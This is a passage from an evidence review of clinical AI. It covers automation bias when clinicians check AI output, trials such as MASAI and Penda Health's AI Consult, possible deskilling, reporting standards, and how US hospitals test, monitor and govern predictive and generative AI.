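Citations are a different kind of explanation because a doctor can read the source and check it. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether each citation supported CORA's answer. When CORA was right and physicians were initially wrong, they switched to the right answer 77% of the time if they thought a citation supported it and 34% of the time if they did not. When CORA was wrong and physicians were initially right, they kept the right answer in 8 of 23 cases (35%) if they thought a citation supported CORA's answer, compared with 23 of 25 (92%) if they did not. The researchers did not assign the citations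 at random, so the questions with convincing citations may have been harder. Still, the large difference suggests that a citation can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

Warnings about particular answers look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, in which three of six ChatGPT recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's score on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating of the recommendation's accuracy, based on three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial does not show whether the warning made them think harder or whether they just followed the traffic light. If they followed the light, it would not protect them when all the models made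 the same mistake.

Experience helps clinicians catch AI errors, but how much it helps varies between studies. In the mammogram study, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their juniors, but still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with one. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans on which software had marked aneurysms (bulges in an artery) that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as normal without the software and only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as normal both times, but the study had too few readers to show that experts are immune.

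The clinicians who benefit most from an AI system may also be least able to catch its errors. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased output greatly reduced the benefit. Testing a system with senior specialists could therefore understate both its benefit and its danger in a clinic staffed by junior physicians.

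### Doctors who improved on bad advice

Clinicians do not always follow bad advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied a model that recommends how much fluid and blood pressure medication to give patients with sepsis. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better overall than the original doctors' treatment, but not in two kinds of complex case. The team then gave six complex cases to 228 American critical care physicians and had five sepsis experts rate every possible treatment.

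Physicians who saw the model's top recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, much more often than the 31.8% they would have achieved by always following it. Physicians without advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), so the trial does not establish that the advice helped.

They did this partly by adjusting the recommendation. When the advice was poor, 39% chose a treatment one step away from it, such as slightly more fluid, compared with 26% of unaided physicians. These nearby treatments were optimal far more often than more distant ones. But the physicians did not consistently spot bad advice. Seeing a recommendation made them more likely to choose exactly that treatment, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations.

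The format of the advice also mattered. A second group saw two or three options to consider, and a third saw options to avoid. These two groups chose optimal treatments only 47.9% and 42.9% of the time, although the researchers had expected the formats to encourage independent thinking. Clinicians using the same model can therefore make quite different decisions depending on the display, so a report has to describe what they saw.

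### Where supervised use worked

The MASAI trial is the best evidence that radiologists and software can work well together. Gommers and colleagues report that Transpara increased sensitivity without reducing specificity, and that the gain was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. The gain applied to invasive cancers but not to those still confined to the milk ducts or lobules. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the software cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% and that screening with it detected 29% more cancers. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* presents the reduction as established, though it could be due to chance.

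The trial's design limited the harm the software's errors could cause. A radiologist read every mammogram, and the software's score only decided whether a second one did too. One radiologist could still find a cancer that the software had wrongly scored as low risk, and the immediate effect of wrongly giving a healthy woman a high score was an extra reading. The trial compared two complete ways of working, so its main results do not show how often radiologists caught the software's mistakes. The overall result matters more to a screening program that copies the whole arrangement, but a program that let the software clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist could not rely on that result.

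At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, software checks the clinicians' work instead of clinicians checking the software's. Most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship. AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reviews the officers' notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers can ignore a yellow signal but must open and acknowledge a red one before continuing. They always make the final decision. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who says the tool helped her find an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

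*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to officers who had the AI tool with visits to officers who did not, 39,849 visits in all. Independent physicians reviewed a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which had involved AI. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits.

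With the software alone, treatment errors fell by only 4% in the first month, which could be chance, and officers left about as many red alerts unresolved as the comparison group, whose alerts were hidden. Penda then made the tool faster, had respected colleagues coach the officers, and told each officer how they ranked on resolving red alerts. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the comparison group. Visits also became longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0.

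The size of the benefit is uncertain. The reviewers judged written notes, and the tool encouraged officers to write longer ones, so some of the apparent improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. Two reviewers of the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. About the same share of patients said they were not feeling better (3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without).

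In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a randomized trial of whether the tool improved patients' health at Penda. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were spread differently across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI patients but only 9% of the control patients. Experts again rated the AI group's diagnoses, notes and treatment plans higher, but the trial did not show that patients recovered better. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool,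 which may have reduced any benefit.

The trial also examined how officers responded to 1,000 red alerts. Experts judged 92% of the alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% to some degree unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered only 28.4% of these decisions justified, counting decisions to follow the advice as well as decisions to reject it. Officers rejected the advice completely only 232 times, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions involved following it partly or fully. Because most of the advice was sound, officers probably erred more often by ignoring some of it than by trusting it too much.

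### When the system does better alone

An accurate system can be much less useful when clinicians ignore its good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model while they worked through written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the physicians' median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who did not have access to it.

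The dermatology study shows the same pattern. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%) and physicians in 82.6%, so physicians would have done better by always accepting its answer. In 61 decisions, a physician who started with a wrong answer did not adopt CORA's right one, whereas in only 17 did a physician abandon a right answer when CORA was wrong. Making clinicians more skeptical could therefore do harm if they also reject more good advice.

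Changing how clinicians and AI systems work together can help. In another trial, 70 clinicians and an AI system assessed cases separately, and the system then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the system's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. Neither AI-assisted score differed significantly from the score of the system alone.

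These results do not mean that hospitals should remove the clinician, because in such experiments the system receives a written case in which somebody has already gathered the important facts. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) tested what happens when ordinary people have to supply the facts. In the study, 1,298 members of the British public read descriptions of medical situations and had to say what might be wrong and where to seek care. Given the full descriptions, language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that used their usual sources. Users often left out important details and did not always recognize the right suggestion when a model gave it.

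The participants were imagining an illness, and real patients might describe their own symptoms better. The participants were not clinicians, so the study provides little evidence about professional oversight. But it shows that a chatbot's high score when working alone can be a very poor guide to how well people will do when they use it. A report on a product for the public therefore needs to include results from a test with members of the public.

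### Effects on clinicians' skills

Even clinicians who can catch AI errors today may lose that ability if they rely on AI for long enough. Agweyu and colleagues raise this concern and cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centers had begun to use AI that points out possible polyps during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval about 2 to 11).

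The study was observational, so the fall may have another cause. The centers' colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. The researchers also did not randomly assign patients to examinations without AI in the second period, so those patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than without it in the first period. That difference could be due to chance, but it may also mean that something besides skill had changed. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a long period and then test them all without it.

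In the Penda study, officers also seem to have learned from the tool to avoid common mistakes before it flagged them. The share of visits in the AI group that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% at the start to 35% by the end, while the rate in the other group stayed between 45% and 50%. But GPT-4o was judging their notes, so the officers may partly have learned to write notes it would not flag, and nobody tested them without the tool. Software that reviews a clinician's decision may preserve skills better than software that makes the first suggestion, because the clinician still has to think first. None of these studies compared the two directly.

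### What to report about the people

A report should state how many clinicians took part, their professions and experience, and what training they had with the system. It should give results by experience, because an average could hide a gap like the 26-point one that Dratsch and colleagues found between senior and junior radiologists when suggestions were wrong.

A validation report should also describe what the clinicians saw and when they saw it, ideally with a screenshot. At Penda, an infant in the AI group died after the tool had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This happened early in the rollout, when red alerts did not appear reliably, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them. A record of the alerts alone would make it look as though the clinician had ignored them. Reports should therefore count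 the alerts that clinicians opened and state how much time the system added or saved per case.

DECIDE-AI already calls for reporting how often users disagreed with the system, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing who was right. An override rate of 10% could mean that clinicians caught every error or that they rejected only good advice. A report needs at least two rates: how often clinicians accepted the output when it was right, and how often they rejected it when it was wrong. In an experiment, researchers can also have clinicians record an answer before they see the output, as Chanda and colleagues did. Without that first answer, it is hard to separate automation bias from ordinary mistakes. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors, counted automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matched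 the software's wrong suggestion, but some trainees might have made the same mistake unaided.

In everyday care, a hospital can ask experts to review a random sample of cases, including those in which clinicians accepted the AI system's output. Reviewing only the cases in which clinicians overrode it would miss every error they failed to notice.

The more accurate the system, the harder it is to measure how well people catch its errors. If a system is wrong in 5% of 1,000 cases, clinicians have only 50 errors to catch. If they catch 25, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate is 37% to 63%. Planting extra errors gives a more precise estimate, but it makes the system seem less reliable than it is, which may make clinicians more careful. Researchers should report whether the errors were real or planted, how common they were, and whether the clinicians knew to expect them.

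Finally, a report should give results by patient group for clinicians and system together. Suppose a system misses 10 of 100 sick men and 20 of 100 sick women. If clinicians catch half of the missed cases in each group, sensitivity rises to 95% for men and 90% for women, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5. If they catch eight of the missed men but only four of the missed women, sensitivity rises to 98% and 84%, and the gap grows to 14 points. Results for the system alone cannot show whether clinicians will narrow or widen the gap. Researchers can test for bias in the clinicians' decisions by changing only the patient. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 physicians with AI assistance were randomly assigned to watch a video of either a white man or a Black woman with chest pain.

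## How hospitals check the AI systems they use

Clinicians see the system's output for one patient at a time, so even a careful clinician is unlikely to notice that it misses disease more often in women than in men, or that it has become less accurate since last year. Detecting these problems requires comparing the system's output with the diagnoses of many patients. The hospital is usually best placed to do this because it holds both sets of records.

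### How many hospitals test their systems

Most of the evidence comes from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association, in which one person answers for each hospital. *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the 2023 answers. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models connected to their patient records, according to MedTech Dive, and 61% of those hospitals had tested the models for accuracy on their own data, but only 44% had tested them for bias.

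ASTP, as ONC was then called, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those hospitals, 82% tested it for accuracy and 74% for bias. These testing rates look much better than the earlier results, but they include hospitals that tested only a few of their models.

| Check on the hospital's own data | At least a few models, 2024 | Most or all models, 2023 | Most or all models, 2024 |
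|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 44% | 57% |
| Monitoring after introduction | 79% | Not asked | 58% |

The last two columns show progress, especially on bias, but more than four in ten hospitals using these models did not consistently test them for bias. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey with a slightly wider definition of a user. It found that 47% of users carried out all three checks on most or all of their models, and 33% did not carry out any of them on that many.

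Even these figures may be too favorable. About half of the hospitals responded, and nobody verified their answers. The survey did not define an adequate test, so a hospital could count either a full validation or a quick look at a few dozen patients as a test. About one in five respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested for bias.

### The gap between rich and poor hospitals

The surveys show large differences between types of hospital. The last three columns of the table give shares of the hospitals that use predictive AI and appear to count only those that checked most or all of their models. Critical access hospitals are very small and mostly remote.

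| Type of hospital, 2024 | Uses predictive AI | Tests accuracy | Tests for bias | Monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 74% | 60% | 61% |

Independent hospitals are less likely than hospitals in health systems to use predictive AI, so fewer of their patients are exposed to its errors. But those that do use it are about half as likely as system hospitals to test it for bias. Between 2023 and 2024, the share testing for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among system hospitals and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals, though the drop could be due to chance.

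Belonging to a hospital system is only a rough sign of wealth. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, used the 2025 survey to examine finances more directly. After adjustment for size, ownership and other features, the fifth of hospitals with the highest operating margins were 13 percentage points more likely than the rest to use predictive AI. Hospitals in the most deprived areas were 6 points less likely to use it. These figures don't measure whether hospitals tested the AI they adopted.

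Richwine and colleagues also found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025. Use of generative AI tools connected to the patient record almost doubled, from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. Richwine and colleagues describe the 77% as more than double the 2024 rate, but the 2024 figure covered only these connected tools. Most hospitals that used generative AI in 2025 used it to write notes from recorded consultations. The paper does not report how many hospitals tested the tools.

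Hospitals that test their predictive models more thoroughly are not always earlier to adopt generative AI. Everson and colleagues found that 40% of the hospitals that consistently carried out all three checks on these models already used generative AI in 2024, compared with 61% of those that carried out only one and 28% of those that carried out none.

### How a committee vets a system

In the 2024 survey, 66% of hospitals using predictive AI had a committee or task force to evaluate it. Three-quarters gave the job to more than one body, and a quarter gave it to four. Sharing the work can combine clinical, technical and legal knowledge, but each body may assume that another has done the testing. Procedures vary, but a thorough review has six steps.

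The committee asks the developer for the validation report, the software version, the intended patients, the threshold and the number of sick patients in each subgroup. It also asks how the developer will announce updates. Now that HTI-5 is ending the model card requirement, a hospital that wants this information has to require it in the contract.

In a **silent trial**, the hospital runs the system without showing its output to clinicians, and later compares that output with the patients' diagnoses. If a hospital admits 15,000 patients a year and 3% of them develop the target condition, it will see about 37 cases a month and need almost four months to reach the 139 cases required for a reasonably precise estimate of sensitivity.

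Stanford Health Care in California has published an unusually full account of a local test. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models for advance care planning* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) compares two models that identify patients who may be nearing the end of life, so that doctors can ask about their wishes. Epic developed one and Stanford the other. Waiting for deaths would have taken too long, so the team asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within a set period and used their answers as the reference standard.

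| | Epic's model | Stanford's model |
|---|---|---|
| General hospital patients flagged | 11% | 38% |
| Sensitivity, general hospital patients | 20% | 69% |
| Hospitalized cancer patients flagged | 21% | 75% |
| Sensitivity, hospitalized cancer patients | 27% | 89% |

Epic's model missed four out of five of the general hospital patients whom clinicians considered at risk, though a lower threshold would have found more of them. A report that gave only the positive predictive value would have made the two models look similar, because clinicians agreed with at least 76% of each model's flags. The reference standard was clinicians' opinion, so the test measured how well the models matched clinicians' expectations, not how well they predicted deaths.

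The committee then compares results between groups of patients. Lu and colleagues found no difference between men and women, but both models had lower sensitivity for Hispanic men whose race the hospital had recorded as "Other." Separate tables for sex and ethnicity might not have shown this. Such checks take much longer than the overall test. If a group supplies 12% of the cases at the hospital with 37 cases a month, collecting 139 cases from that group will take more than two and a half years. Most committees will have to use stored records as well or accept a wide confidence interval.

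An accurate system can still be useless if staff cannot act on its output. Suppose it raises 30 alerts a day, of which five are correct, and the response team has time for ten. If the team picks alerts at random, it will reach an average of fewer than two of the five patients a day. Stanford later added simulations of this kind to its reviews, along with an ethics assessment and a financial forecast. *Standing on FURM Ground* (Callahan et al., 2024) describes the first six systems that went through the process, two of which moved on to planning and implementation. If a committee approves a system for use, it should record the version, the threshold, the eligible patients and who will respond to alerts.

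When a hospital monitors an AI system, short-term results are hard to interpret because they vary by chance. If the hospital has 20 cases a month and the system normally catches 60% of them, it will catch 12 in an average month, but anything from 8 to 16 would be unremarkable. A month with 8 therefore does not prove that sensitivity has fallen to 40%. Over six months, the system should catch about 72 of 120 cases, and a total of 48 would be clear evidence of a problem. Staff can get an earlier warning by tracking the number of alerts and the share of missing inputs, since neither depends on a final diagnosis.

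**Withdrawal.** The committee should decide in advance what would justify switching the system off and who has the authority to do it. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital deactivated Epic's sepsis model in April 2020, after the pandemic changed the hospital's mix of patients and caused spurious alerts. The software had not changed, so a review triggered only by software updates would have missed the problem.

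### National guidance and shared registries

Hospitals can draw on outside guidance when they design this process. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on responsible AI use with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and other organizations. The guidance has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency toward patients, data security, ongoing quality monitoring, safety incident reporting, risk and bias assessment, and staff training.

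The guidance gives a hospital's leaders a reason to fund a committee, and it treats monitoring as part of the hospital's work instead of leaving it to the vendor. But it is voluntary, and it sets no minimum sensitivity or sample size and no maximum performance gap between groups, so a hospital could follow it and still run a weak test. The two organizations planned to release detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification later. Certification would show patients that a hospital has a process for checking its AI, but not how well any particular system works there.

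The guidance also encourages hospitals to report AI safety incidents confidentially to an independent body. Confidentiality makes staff more willing to admit mistakes. But other hospitals using the same product may then learn of a problem only if the body analyzes the reports and publishes a warning.

Hospitals can share more routine results through registries. Through its recognition program, ARCH-AI, the American College of Radiology expects imaging departments to keep a list of their AI products, test each one locally and monitor it. The College's registry, Assess-AI, collects the software's results along with information from radiologists' reports, and lets a department compare its figures with those of other sites. A hospital with few cases can then see whether a product is performing badly elsewhere.

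The main weakness of this method is its reference standard. If radiologists see the software's output before they write their reports, automation bias will make their reports agree with it more often. A product whose mistakes radiologists accept could therefore look better in the registry than one whose mistakes they catch. Biopsies or later diagnoses for a sample of patients would give a more reliable check.

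### The dispute over who is responsible

Testing and monitoring cost money, and a failure can lead to a lawsuit, so hospitals, doctors and companies disagree about who should be responsible. The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI devices made this disagreement public. According to Medmarc's *FDA Seeks Feedback on Oversight of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the paper suggests that health care institutions and payers, as well as developers, might help track performance. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

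Provider groups argued in their comments that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices because those companies are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

AHA (2025), an earlier letter to the FDA, sets out the hospitals' case in more detail. It argues that vendors must be responsible for the continued integrity of their products, because hospitals cannot easily find flaws in a model whose workings they cannot see. The AHA wants standards that require vendors to measure performance after sale, set levels that would trigger further investigation, and tell users how the product is performing. The FDA's system for reporting device problems would also collect more information, including whether a model had become unstable or patients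 now differed from those in the training data. The AHA also asks for training, technical help and possibly grants for rural and other hospitals that lack the staff to monitor AI.

The AHA asks the FDA to confirm that its monitoring standards would not apply to decision support software that falls outside the legal definition of a device. This would leave a gap, because many of the predictive tools in patient records may be software of this kind, for which hospitals have no FDA summary. About half of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 used some models they had developed themselves, so the exemption would free some hospitals, as well as vendors, from the standards.

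The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, says liability should fall on whoever is best placed to manage the risk of poor performance. A speaker on an AMA panel, quoted in Medical Economics, said people currently tend to hold the physician ultimately responsible. The panel called for mandatory disclosure by developers, so that physicians know what a tool can and cannot do. One panelist wanted information to pass from developers to health systems, then to clinicians and patients in turn.

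Under the AMA's principle, responsibility can fall on the hospital as well as the developer. The developer is best placed to prevent errors that come from its training data or from an update, but the hospital is better placed to prevent harm from setting the wrong threshold or introducing a system without enough staff to answer its alerts. HealthExec's *Medical staff must have a say in what AI is adopted* reports that AMA policy also says medical staff should take part from the outset in choosing and introducing hospital AI. That would give doctors some control over these decisions, and so some responsibility for them.

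Industry groups accept that developers should test their products, but want flexible rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) says developers should show how well a device performs each intended task, where it is unreliable, what remains uncertain and which safeguards it needs. It opposes judging a device by its general "competency." The evidence it proposes would be more useful to a hospital than a single benchmark score, but it is meant for the FDA's review and would not automatically reach hospitals or the public. In an earlier letter, CTA, a technology trade association, said that few established protocols existed for deciding who should monitor generative AI after its introduction, and asked the FDA to avoid burdensome mandates.

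The Chamber also argues that the FDA should consider human review, including the reviewer's qualifications, when it judges how risky a device is. This is reasonable if reviewers catch mistakes, but clinicians often missed them in the experiments with deliberately wrong output. A company that wants credit for human review should therefore have to report how often reviewers accept correct output and reject incorrect output. Otherwise, the company could provide less evidence because of a safeguard that nobody had tested.

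Developers and hospitals need information from each other to check an AI system fully. A developer knows when the model has changed and can compare results across many hospitals, but it usually needs those hospitals' diagnoses to know whether the output was right. Hospitals may not know that the model has changed. Developers would need to tell them about updates and known failures, and hospitals would need to send results back.

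### What local tests can find, and what they miss

A local test can reveal problems that a developer could not have measured in advance. The hospital's scanners may produce different images, its laboratory may return results too late, or its patients may be sicker. The right threshold for Epic's sepsis model differed so much between Michigan and Emory that no average from other hospitals would have suited either.

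Small hospitals have the most trouble testing AI systems on their own patients. If a rural hospital admits 1,000 patients a year and 2% develop sepsis, it will need about seven years to collect 139 cases. The developer will probably have replaced the software by then. The hospital can still check that the data arrive correctly and that staff can handle the alerts, but it must rely on larger studies or pooled results to estimate sensitivity, especially for subgroups.

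Incomplete demographic records can also make a subgroup result wrong. Suppose a system finds 45 of the 50 sick patients recorded as Hispanic, a sensitivity of 90%. If another 20 sick Hispanic patients have no ethnicity on record and the system finds only 10 of them, the true sensitivity is 79%. Lu and colleagues named poor demographic data as one of the most common barriers to routine audits. A local test will also miss any bias in the hospital's own diagnoses, because it uses those diagnoses as its reference standard.

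The audit at Stanford took 115 hours of staff time over eight to ten months for two models. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals using AI used it for about nine purposes on average. At Stanford's rate, testing one model for each purpose would take more than 500 hours, or over a quarter of one person's working year, and updates would mean repeating some of the work. A large health system can share that work among its hospitals, which may help explain why hospitals that belong to a system test so much more often.

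Hospitals seldom publish their tests of AI systems. In the 2023 survey, about six in ten hospitals that used predictive models reported testing them for accuracy. Hundreds of hospitals used the first version of Epic's sepsis model, yet the meta-analysis of that version could pool only three studies. Hospitals have no general duty to publish local tests, and turning an internal check into a journal paper takes time that a safety committee may not have. A hospital considering a widely used system may therefore have to repeat other hospitals' work, and one that cannot afford its own test may never learn their results.
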